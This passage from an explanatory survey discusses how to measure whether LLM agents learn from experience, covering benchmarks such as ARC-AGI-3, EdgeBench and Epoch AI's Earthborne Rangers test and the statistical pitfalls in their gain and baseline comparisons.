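A model may do better with notes from earlier games simply because the notes contain sensible general advice. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) checked for this using Twenty Questions, in which a player tries to identify one of 157 words by asking yes-or-no questions. The model wrote itself a strategy after five games in one condition and from the rules alone in another.

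The strategies based on experience raised the scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 by 4% to 6%, while those based only on the rules lowered them by 9% to 48%. The benefit therefore came from the games and not just from having a written strategy. The results differed in Who Is Undercover, where players try to spot the one person with a different secret word. Claude won 12.5% of its games with no strategy, 15.6% with one based on experience and 31.3% with one based only on the rules. Each condition had 32 games, so the rise from 12.5% to 15.6% was one extra win.

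Wang and colleagues also tried AIME, the mathematics competition that Asawa gave as an example of a series with little to learn. Claude's score did not change with experience, and the other two scores fell.

Eight students also played 20 rounds each of Twenty Questions, and all finished with higher cumulative scores than Claude, the best of the three models. Wang and colleagues saw noticeable improvement after a single game and concluded that people learn faster than the models. This is plausible, but a cumulative score also reflects how well a player starts. Researchers can't reset a person's memory between games to get a stateless score, so a fairer comparison would need a second group of people who each play only once.

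### Ten purchases by the same customer

*Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (Yang, Yen and colleagues, 2025) separates learning within a task from learning across tasks. In its benchmark, BELA, a model acts as a shop assistant who asks a simulated customer questions, recommends a product and receives feedback. In the main test, the same customer comes back ten times to buy different kinds of product. Each product has a score for how much the customer would like it, and the model's regret is the gap between the best product's score and the recommended product's score.

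GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 failed to improve from one purchase to the next. Within a single conversation, GPT-5.4's recommendations got better as it asked more questions. But it asked roughly as many questions on the tenth visit as on the first, although it could have learned a lot about the customer by then.

One possible explanation is that the earlier visits contained nothing useful. To test this, Yang and colleagues ran each visit five times with GPT-5.4, chose a conversation in which the model had asked about the customer's deeper preferences, and started the next visit from it. Regret then fell over the ten visits, and the model needed fewer questions. In one case, it began by asking whether the customer wanted solar-powered or low-voltage products. By the tenth visit, it was checking a preference for natural materials that it had already identified.

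Choosing the best of five conversations could lower regret on its own, but the effect should be about the same on every visit, so it doesn't easily explain a steady decline. The result suggests that GPT-5.4 could use good information about a customer but didn't reliably ask for it. A test that supplies the history in one long prompt would not reveal this weakness.

### The same game again

He and colleagues avoid differences in difficulty altogether by repeating one task. In He, Liu and colleagues' *EvoTest* (2025), an agent plays the same text adventure several times, and the software returns the game to an identical starting state after each attempt. With enough repetitions, a rising curve is then good evidence of learning. The researchers summarise each curve as

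AUC = (sum of the scores in all attempts) / (number of attempts × maximum score)

AUC (area under the curve) combines starting skill with improvement, so it can't replace gain. An agent that scores 50% on every attempt has an AUC of 0.5, and so does one whose score rises steadily from 0% to 100%.

In He and colleagues' method, a second model studies each attempt and then rewrites the player's instructions, memory and settings. It outperformed the strongest instructions-only method by 38% and was the only method to win any games, winning two of the six. The memory includes actions that raised the score in particular situations, so the player can repeat them when those situations recur. The player has to explore to find these actions, but repeating them is closer to retention. Testing the player on a different adventure game would show how much of the improvement carried over.

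At the other extreme, tasks may have so little in common that no memory system can help. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared series in which later tasks could reuse parts of earlier solutions, evidence or working methods with series in which nothing was guaranteed to be reusable. Differences between memory systems were much clearer in the first kind. In the second, gains were often small and memory sometimes made performance worse.

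A gain near zero may mean that the system can't learn, or that the earlier tasks contained nothing useful for the later ones. A large gain on a series of tasks designed for reusing earlier experience may overstate the benefit in ordinary work, where useful experience is mixed with much that is irrelevant.

### Noise and missing controls

Gain is the difference between two measured scores, and random variation in either one affects it. If individual runs have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the gain is

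σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stateful and stateless runs. In Continual Learning Bench, Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with memory but only once without it, so the variance would be σ²/5 + σ², or 1.2σ². Their intervals count only the variation between stateful runs, which is 0.2σ². If stateless runs vary just as much, the true margins of error are about 2.4 times as wide, and the best system's ±3.6 becomes almost ±9. The correction may be smaller in practice, since a stateless run can't build on its own early mistakes.

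The survival estimates suggest that the problem is real. Without memory, GPT-5.4's total score on that series ranged from 0.38 to 1.38 across its five set-ups, although several of them should behave much alike when there is nothing to remember. The notepad set-up had the highest of these baselines and scored 0.90 lower with its notes. This result lowered its overall normalised gain by about 8 points. Repeating the run without memory could show whether the notes reduced the score or the baseline was high by chance.

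In Continual AutoResearch, the benchmark of small machine-learning projects, Qin and colleagues based most comparisons on a single pair of runs. They repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its gain in how quickly it found good solutions averaged 6.1 points but varied by up to 7.1 points between repeats. Its final results were 0.8 points worse, and that difference varied by at most 0.75 points.

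Even a reliable gain may have causes other than learning. In a separate experiment, Qin and colleagues gave agents written notes from earlier projects, notes from unrelated projects, or no notes. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and irrelevant notes improved the final results by similar amounts. The notes may have helped as general advice would, by encouraging a more careful approach. An ordinary comparison of stateful and stateless runs can't distinguish this effect from learning something specific about the tasks.

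### Ceilings and failing baselines

A system that already scores high may have little left to gain. In Qin and colleagues' tests, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the best final results without memory, about 80 points out of 100, and memory lowered both scores by just under a point. Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.3 without memory and gained 7.6 points with it. The stronger models may already have known what Sonnet 4.6 had to learn, so its larger gain doesn't show that it is the better learner. Dividing each gain by the points still available doesn't fully solve the problem, because nobody knows how many of those points a perfect learner could gain.

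The result also depends on when the tester measures it. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with memory were ahead by an average of 24 points. By the deadline, agents without memory had mostly caught up, and the lead was 1.2 points. A tester who recorded only final results would have missed that memory saved a lot of time.

A system can also have a large gain because its stateless version fails badly. On the survival estimates in Continual Learning Bench, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of the twelve systems and the lowest score. Its total rose from about −1.58 to −0.78, still below the zero that a system would get by giving every group of patients the study's average survival rate.

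On the database questions, the best system's stateless score often fell to zero while its stateful score held up. Asawa and colleagues point out that the gain came more from these stateless failures than from improvement over the series. Avoiding such failures is useful, but if an agent without memory fails because it runs out of queries, memory may help mainly by saving a few queries. Reporting the stateful and stateless scores next to the gain makes these cases easy to spot.

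### How long a series needs to be

Most of these series are short. Continual Learning Bench has 12 to 120 tasks per series, *EvaLearn* has seven, and Continual AutoResearch has three to five. *Continual Learning Exam*, which covers 89 professional roles, has five levels per series. Longer series cost more, and a full run of Continual Learning Bench already costs up to $63 per system.

A short series of tasks can understate learning, because the early tasks make up much of the average and a system has little experience to draw on in them. On Qin and colleagues' artificial datasets, four of the five agents benefited more from memory on every later task than on the first.

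A short series can also hide problems that appear later. When Wang and colleagues continued Twenty Questions for 50 rounds, Claude's advantage from experience was clearest in the first five and then shrank, while DeepSeek-V3 began to do worse after five rounds as it kept revising its strategy. Over hundreds of tasks, an agent would also have to compress or discard much of its record, and a mistake that survived in its notes could affect every later task. Qin and colleagues' series were too short to test this, and they suggest using series of hundreds of tasks.

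## Learning an unfamiliar environment by acting in it

Gain shows how much a system's earlier experience helped, but not how much experience it needed. Two ferry clerks might both end the month pricing every ticket correctly, one after serving 10 passengers and the other after serving 500. Learning efficiency is improvement per unit of experience:

learning efficiency = improvement in performance / amount of experience

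The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that tests of general intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, instead of how well it does a particular task. Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of computer games that puts this idea into practice.

Improvement per hour, or per dollar of computing, is a different measure, and a system can do well on it through search alone, by trying many things and keeping whatever works best. In one of the foundation's games, a player who presses buttons at random has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level. A program that made 1,000 random attempts would have a 94% chance of winning at least once, without learning anything about the game. On a fast computer this might take only minutes, so the program would score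 well on improvement per hour despite scoring very poorly per move.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 25 of them public. On each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Its only standing instruction is that it is playing a game and should try to win. The agent has to find out what the keys do, which patches of colour are objects, and what counts as winning.

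Each game has several levels, and the first is an easy tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far, so an agent that got through the first by luck will probably get stuck. The designers also checked that random play would almost never win the later levels.

The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and characters with goals. They contain no words, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". This should reduce the advantage of knowledge from training, as de Wynter also tried to do with artificial strings. But de Wynter supplied the examples, while an agent in ARC-AGI-3 only gets evidence from its own actions. For example, it has to click on the blue square to find out what the square does.

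To set the human baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game at a test centre in San Francisco. They had never seen the game and got no instructions. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. For each level, it used the median number of actions among the people who completed it as the baseline.

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. The baseline for each level also excludes people who failed it, so it probably represents someone a bit better at these games than the average participant.

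### The score for one level

The score for a completed level is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the agent used. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. An agent that uses 25 has a ratio of 0.8 and scores 64%. One that uses 40 scores 25%, and one that uses 100 scores 4%. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number, so hardly any completed level scores below 4%. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero.

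An agent that beats the baseline earns a small bonus. The formula limits the level score to 1.15², or about 132%, although the report's text gives the limit as 115%. The discrepancy has little effect on the final result, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on three levels and fails the fourth gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

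Squaring the ratio penalizes search heavily, but search can still earn points. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning entry scored 12.58% using a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the picture. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the top two entries as exploring as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination.

Only actions that affect the game count toward the score. An agent can reason for an hour between two moves without lowering its score, so the test measures how efficiently the agent uses experience, regardless of how much computation it uses.

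The score combines the actions spent learning how a level works with those spent completing it. Suppose a player who already knew the 20-action level could finish it in 12. The baseline then includes 8 actions spent on learning. An agent that finishes in 16 spent 4 on learning, so it learned the level with half the experience, although its total is only 20% lower. The foundation estimates how many actions an informed player would need, which makes this comparison possible, but the official score doesn't use that estimate.

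The scoring has also changed since launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes an earlier version in which the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, and agents got no bonus for beating it. The newer baseline is easier to match, so later scores aren't strictly comparable with the first ones, though the first ones were so low that this hardly matters.

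### Two harnesses and two questions

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. Nine months later, one model had a perfect score. Part of the increase came from a second harness.

The standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface. Between moves, it discards the model's hidden reasoning and keeps only the notes the model wrote. The provider adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning between moves and compacts the record when it gets long.

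ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it, a setup closer to how a customer would use the model.

The second harness followed a dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in the official test in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed the model completing all six levels of a game once it could retain its reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the official leaderboard. With these settings, the model scored 38.3% overall, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet responded that it was fair to use general settings available to all customers if testers reported them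 clearly, but not to use software custom-made for the benchmark.

The improvement was probably smaller than a jump from 7.8% to 38.3%, because the 7.8% is from the private games, which are harder. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, which fits better with the tripling mentioned in OpenAI's title.

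### From below 1% to 100%

The table shows scores on the private games used to test commercial models. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Same harness for all developers | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
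| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to need as few actions as people. In one run with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Models that had learned how a game worked generally needed about as many actions as people did, although ARC Prize had expected them to need many more even once they could complete the games.

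The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the foundation's human participants cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Measuring improvement per dollar would therefore reverse the ranking of the two.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores also help explain why it did worse with the standard harness. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, and it solved nearly everything with the adapter, so it could work out the rules of these games. The 37 points it lost with the standard harness must come mostly from how it preserved and used what it had found out, which is at least partly a matter of retention.

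Scores were higher with the adapter than with the standard harness at every reasoning setting. With the adapter, they were between 96.7% and 99.9%. With the standard harness, they ranged from 62.7% at the highest setting to 17.5% at the low setting, but rose to 35.2% with reasoning switched off. That rise may occur because a model without hidden reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

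### Games that only look new

A player who already knows a type of game will need few actions, and an observer could mistake this for fast learning. So the score measures learning efficiency only to the extent that the games are new to the model.

Earlier tests in the series had this problem. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 used puzzles made of coloured grids, which models received as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the right colour for each number, although the prompt never mentioned colours. The model had evidently seen many of these puzzles in training. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, so practising on the public games should help less.

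A developer could still train a model on large numbers of similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than the older model on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on similar games, but they don't show what Anthropic used.

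The records of GPT-6 Astra's games contain better evidence of learning during play. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way around, then added rules for combat, and then a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Prior knowledge of mazes would help with the first program, but GPT-6 Astra still had to work out how these guards behaved.

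A stateless run would give more direct evidence. A tester could start an agent on the fifth level of a game and compare the number of actions it needs there with the number needed by one that has played the first four levels. If the numbers were about the same, the experienced agent would have learned little of use from the earlier levels, however efficient it looked.

### What a perfect score leaves open

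Shortly after launch, Chollet said any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. When scores did rise rapidly, ARC Prize called it meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. It had said from the start that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

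Its reason is that the games are deterministic and closed, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result and every level has a fixed goal. These properties make learning easier.

Players can trust a single observation, because a lever that opens a door once will open it every time. If the lever worked only 70% of the time, a player would have to press it about 37 times to distinguish it from one that worked half the time (with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the difference). Most business decisions are more like the unreliable lever, because even a good sales forecast can turn out wrong.

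Rules that a player has discovered also stay true. Later levels add rules but, unlike the database migration in Continual Learning Bench, don't invalidate old ones without warning. The games therefore test how an agent adapts to newly discovered conditions much more than how it adapts to changed ones. Mistakes also do little harm, since many games have an undo button and the only penalty is a few extra actions. Once an agent has found the goal of a level, it never has to decide whether the goal is worth pursuing or when the work is good enough.

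The median human attempt at these games lasted 7.4 minutes, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would still be learning after a day.

Other tests cover some of these gaps. The poker series in Continual Learning Bench involves both luck and changes of opponent. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes AA-Robotics-Sim, in which models control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model gets five practice runs per task and can save instructions for itself before it faces scenes with a different layout and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, but none of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine. A second score without the practice runs would show how much the models learned from them.

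The foundation's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Faisal reports that it should launch in early 2027.

### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested learning on much longer and less tidy tasks. The benchmark, from the Chinese company ByteDance, has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. An agent can work on each one for at least 12 hours. Human experts' recorded effort averages 57 hours per task.

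The agent can run its own tests at any time. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which applies hidden tests and returns feedback such as a score or a list of failures. In one task, the agent has to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational wave detected, starting from the raw data.

The researchers ran five models three times on each task and recorded the best score so far as time passed. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's results closely followed a curve with three parameters:

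S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of S_max, and β controls how steep the curve is. For an imaginary agent with S_max = 60, t_mid = 1 hour and β = 1, the score would be 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 50 after five and 55 after eleven. Each further improvement takes longer. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models, averaged 39.0 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve.

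The curve accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the average score (average R² of 0.998). When fitted to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the remaining hours to within about a point. Progress on single tasks was much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Three other S-shaped curves fitted the averages almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39, so the data are not strong evidence for this particular formula.

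### Learning or continued search

Zhu and colleagues call these results a scaling law of learning from environments. But a graph of the best score so far can never fall, and an agent that learned nothing could produce the same curve.

Imagine an agent that keeps making independent guesses. On a given task, it has a constant chance λ per hour of hitting on the solution, so the probability that it has solved the task by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Some tasks are easier than others, so λ varies. If it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/t_mid, which gives many hard tasks and a few easy ones, the average over all tasks is

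average score = 1 − t_mid / (t_mid + t) = 1 / (1 + t_mid / t)

This is the *EdgeBench* formula with β = 1 and a maximum score of 1, so even a close fit to this curve is not evidence that agents are learning.

Repeated attempts could raise the best score by luck, so the researchers ran a control. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six separate two-hour attempts, each starting from scratch. The continuous runs reached 43.0 points, while the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1. So repeated attempts alone don't explain the model's performance, at least on these tasks.

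The difference of 6.9 points may still not be entirely due to learning. Some of the software tasks require changes to thousands of lines of code. An agent that has to discard its work every two hours may never have time to finish them, even if it would have learned nothing more by continuing.

A third condition could separate the benefit of saved work from the benefit of learning. Every two hours, the tester would replace the agent with a fresh copy that received the current solution but not the conversation, the notes or the record of feedback. If the fresh copies did as well as the continuous run, the continuous run's advantage would come from the saved work. If they did worse, for example by repeating experiments that had already failed, the difference would measure what the agent had learned.

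Some details of the existing runs do look like learning. On the gravitational-wave task, a GPT-5.5 agent made 224 submissions, of which only 27 noticeably improved its best score. But unlike a random search, the agent used feedback to decide what to improve. When the feedback showed that its estimates of the black holes' speed and separation were the weakest part, the agent concentrated on them and raised that part of the score from 64.2 to 89.0 within about an hour.

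The effect of a larger context window is harder to interpret. On 42 tasks, giving Opus 4.8 a window of 1 million tokens instead of 200,000 raised its score by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 points after twelve. If the larger window helped mainly by letting the agent build on accumulated experience, its advantage should probably have grown over time.

### Doubling every three months

Zhu and colleagues also estimate that agents' learning speed, defined as the number of points an agent gains in two hours, doubles about every three months. They used 18 tasks on which all the models scored similarly on their first attempt, about 7 points on average, so that better-informed models wouldn't have a head start. Learning speed rose roughly eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It therefore doubled about every 74 days, slightly faster than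 the trend fitted to the two best models at each date.

Models with equal first scores may still differ in what they know, especially when the scores are this low. Two programmers might both hand in a bare outline that earns 7 points, and the more experienced one would then improve it faster without learning anything new. Much of the eightfold rise could come from newer models being better at science and programming.

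Models can also get different amounts of experience in the same two hours. A faster model can run more tests and make more submissions, so it may gain more points per hour without learning more from each result. Zhu and colleagues checked this and found that submission rates had not risen consistently, while newer models turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements. More frequent attempts alone therefore probably don't explain the trend. Plotting the score against the number of submissions and local tests would measure learning efficiency more closely, though a more skilled agent could still improve faster without being a better learner.

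## Whether the model or its surrounding software does the learning

In most systems, an agent's weights stay frozen during a long interaction, so any lasting improvement has to be stored as text, such as the record of the interaction, the agent's notes or a summary of both. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes such a system as a fixed model F_θ inside a harness Hₙ, the software surrounding the model, where n counts the steps of the interaction. Since the weights θ never change, any lasting improvement must come from changes to the harness.

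In many harnesses, the model writes the notes and decides what to put in them, so frozen weights don't necessarily mean that the harness does all the learning. A ferry clerk who keeps a logbook of difficult fares has learned something, even if she can't work out those fares without it. More of the credit would go to the harness if it wrote the notes and chose which ones the model read for each task.

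### Changing one part at a time

A tester can estimate how much each part matters by changing one and keeping the other fixed. If s(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H, then

effect of the model = s(M₂, H) − s(M₁, H)

effect of the harness = s(M, H₂) − s(M, H₁)

The effect of the harness varies widely between tests. It was large for GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's games, but Asawa and colleagues report the same average gain for Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether it used its plain history or Claude Code.

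The people who write a harness's instructions also contribute to the learning. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested several harnesses on a series of puzzles and found that most did not learn measurably as shipped. They memorised much more when given simple expert guidance, so the default instructions had evidently not made clear to the models what to store. Most of the runs used fairly small models, and stronger ones may need less guidance.

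The two effects can also interact. If one model does better in the first harness and another does better in the second, which model learns better depends on the harness. This has happened with a board game.

### An obscure board game

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which an agent plays Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. The player explores a wilderness using a deck of 24 cards and tries to complete up to 21 objectives. The benchmark covers the first five days of the game's story, which take a person 2 to 4 hours to play. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised how to win, and because mastering it can take dozens of playthroughs.

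The agents got the rules, a card database, a map and a place to keep notes. They played 10 or 30 times and knew that only the last 20% of playthroughs would count. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs, and all stayed far below the 20 objectives of one experienced human player. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher.

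One weakness was tactical. Enemies and obstacles cause fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Epoch AI's figures fit a simple formula:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

An expert takes 0.6 fatigue per round and gets 15 rounds a day, while random play takes 3.5 and gets 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, about halfway between the two, which left them only 7.7 rounds a day to complete objectives, about half as many as the expert.

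The agents also tried few decks, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Epoch AI sorted decks into 32 types and found that each model used its most-used type in 50% to 100% of its practice playthroughs.

A model could fail to improve at a game because it can't work out the lessons, doesn't write them down, or can't apply them. To test the last possibility separately, Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. Scores rose by 2 to 3.5 objectives, which Epoch AI considered modest for what was essentially an answer key. This suggests that the models had trouble using good advice as well as producing it. But the guide was part of the problem, because the improvement was larger when Epoch AI later replaced it with one that recommended a specific deck and gave step-by-step instructions.

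The launch report acknowledged that a better harness might bring out more learning. Epoch AI had informally tried code execution, Claude Code and Codex, without significant improvement.

### Ten playthroughs against two

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's home page, records how the test has changed since then. The first revision, on 27 July, added a comparison with agents that had almost no chance to practise:

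learning score = best of the last two playthroughs out of ten − best of two playthroughs out of two

In the short run, the agent knows that both playthroughs count and that it should score as high as possible from the start. The learning score is a form of gain, but its baseline isn't fully stateless. Two playthroughs of a long game give the agent a lot of experience, and an agent that learns quickly during the first will raise both scores. The learning score doesn't capture that part of the improvement.

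The same revision changed the main score from the average of the final playthroughs to the better of the last two. If a model's playthroughs average μ objectives and vary around this with standard deviation σ, following a bell curve, the expected value of the better of two is

μ + σ/√π ≈ μ + 0.56σ

With a standard deviation of 2 objectives, the new rule adds about 1.1 objectives to the score even if the model plays no better, so scores from before and after the revision are not comparable. The learning score largely avoids this problem because it uses the better of two playthroughs on both sides of its comparison.

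Between 15 July and 15 August, Epoch AI also had people play under similar conditions. It recruited 15 participants from the designers' personal and professional networks, but two dropped out early. The others played through a text interface to the same game software and earned $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores. The best completed all 21 objectives.

Epoch AI measured human learning by comparing each person's scored playthroughs with their first two. This could exaggerate the learning, since participants knew that the early playthroughs didn't count and could have used them to explore. Epoch AI read the game records and found nobody treating the early playthroughs as throwaways.

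### How often to shorten the record

Each playthrough is so long that the harness compacts the record several times, and the agents can be sure of keeping specific information only by writing it in their notes. At launch, compaction started at 250,000 tokens. In July, Epoch AI raised the threshold to about 90% of each model's context window. In August it compared the two settings for five models, and four did better with the lower threshold, even though the higher one would seem to make learning easier.

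| Model | Score with the lower threshold minus score with the higher one, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 |

One objective is worth 4.8 points, so the setting changed GPT-5.5's score by the equivalent of almost three objectives. Lowering the threshold changed the gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 by 25.2 points, or more than five objectives. A tester who tried only one setting could have drawn quite different conclusions about which model was better at the game, depending on which one they chose.

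It isn't clear why a longer record hurt GPT-5.5. Models often handle long inputs worse than short ones, as in the tests with hundreds of examples, and frequent summaries may have removed distracting material.

Epoch AI first responded by running every model at both thresholds and reporting the better result. This is fairer, though the better of two noisy results tends to be a little too high. Since September, Epoch AI has run all models at 250,000 tokens except the Fable series, the only models it found to benefit significantly from a higher threshold.

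Each model also uses its developer's compaction service where one exists, so a difference between an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model may come partly from how each company's service writes summaries.

### One powerful card

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a staff page that summarises one researcher's reports. It did this by exploiting a single card that let it skip much of the game, including travelling carefully and managing fatigue. Earlier models had played the card without discovering everything it could do. The best human player had used it in the same way.

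Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September and removed it from the reference materials. It accepted that the strategy was legitimate, but wanted to measure learning more broadly, not just whether a model could find "one weird trick". Tests on several other leading models showed no significant change in their scores, so the ban probably didn't affect the older results much.

One argument for leaving the card in is that working out that a card is far stronger than it looks is a good example of learning. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called it a creative way to break the benchmark. But agents could look up cards before their first game. If GPT-6 Astra recognised the card's potential from its description, practice had little to do with the perfect scores. A two-playthrough run with the card allowed could help to show whether this happened, because an agent that needed practice to find the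 trick would do much worse with only two playthroughs.

The September revision also added a second harness, in which a head agent can direct up to four subagents that play at the same time. Models had kept trying the same strategies, and Epoch AI wanted to see whether subagents would explore more widely. The head agent can play games itself or leave them all to the subagents, so a good result would depend on several copies of the model and on the software that passes messages between them. The public charts show only single-agent runs.

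### An outside audit

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, to review the original version of EBR-bench in July. The auditors found the game "extremely well constructed" as a test of play, but were less convinced by it as a test of continual learning, which is learning that builds up over a series of tasks. They concluded that EBR-bench "may measure continual learning" but is weakened partly by not bringing out the models' full ability to learn this way. They also found a bug in the game software, which Epoch AI fixed in August.

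The table gives the auditors' suggestions for measuring learning and Epoch AI's replies, which date from October.

| Suggestion | Reply |
|---|---|
| Run agents without notes or compaction to isolate what these contribute | Partly accepted. The two-playthrough runs greatly reduce both, and a game without either would be impractical |
| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly, because they left contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes in them | Declined. Keeping notes in order is part of the ability |
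| Allow many more playthroughs | Declined. Runs of 18 playthroughs cost much more and had little effect |
| Warn agents before compaction and time it to fit breaks in the game | Declined. Coping with compaction is also part of the ability |
| Use one compaction method for every model | Declined, although the argument was compelling. Customers would use the developer's own method |

Epoch AI agreed that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn. Epoch prefers to measure how models and the systems around them perform "out of the box".

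This is a reasonable choice for someone deciding which product to use, because an employer won't usually reorganise an agent's notes for it. It is less suitable for safety testing, which Epoch AI gave as one reason to care about learning. Epoch AI pointed out in its launch report that testing a model before release becomes harder if the model can learn dangerous skills afterwards. Safety testers therefore need to know what the model could learn in the best available harness, and a low score in a plain one could be falsely reassuring.

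The two-playthrough comparison also answers only part of the auditors' question, because it shows whether more practice leads to a better score but not whether the improvement came from the agent's notes, the developer's summaries or the remaining record. Epoch AI could test the notes by giving one model's notes to a fresh copy of the same model and then to a different model. If both did well, most of the useful learning would be in the notes. If only the fresh copy did well, the notes might depend on knowledge that the two copies shared.

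### Scores since October

At the time of the audit, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models achieved two or three more. Epoch AI also observed that stronger models took better notes. The launch report's title is therefore out of date. The models that now learn the game do so with frozen weights.

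These learning scores are still uncertain. Epoch AI cut its larger experiments from ten runs to five in September. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 objectives, the standard error of a learning score from five long and five short runs would be

√(3²/5 + 3²/5) ≈ 1.9 objectives

A gain of two objectives could then easily be due to chance, while a gain of five probably would not be. But the five-objective gain comes from a single setting, and the highest of several results is likely to be partly due to chance.

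On the public leaderboard, leading models have averaged above the median human since GPT-6 Astra's release and occasionally match the best human. But models have also become much better at other card games. Epoch AI reports that by October they won over 90% of Slay the Spire games at the easiest setting, though they could barely beat the game a few months earlier. Some of the improvement at Earthborne Rangers may likewise come from starting out as stronger players.

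### Eight methods and four kinds of change

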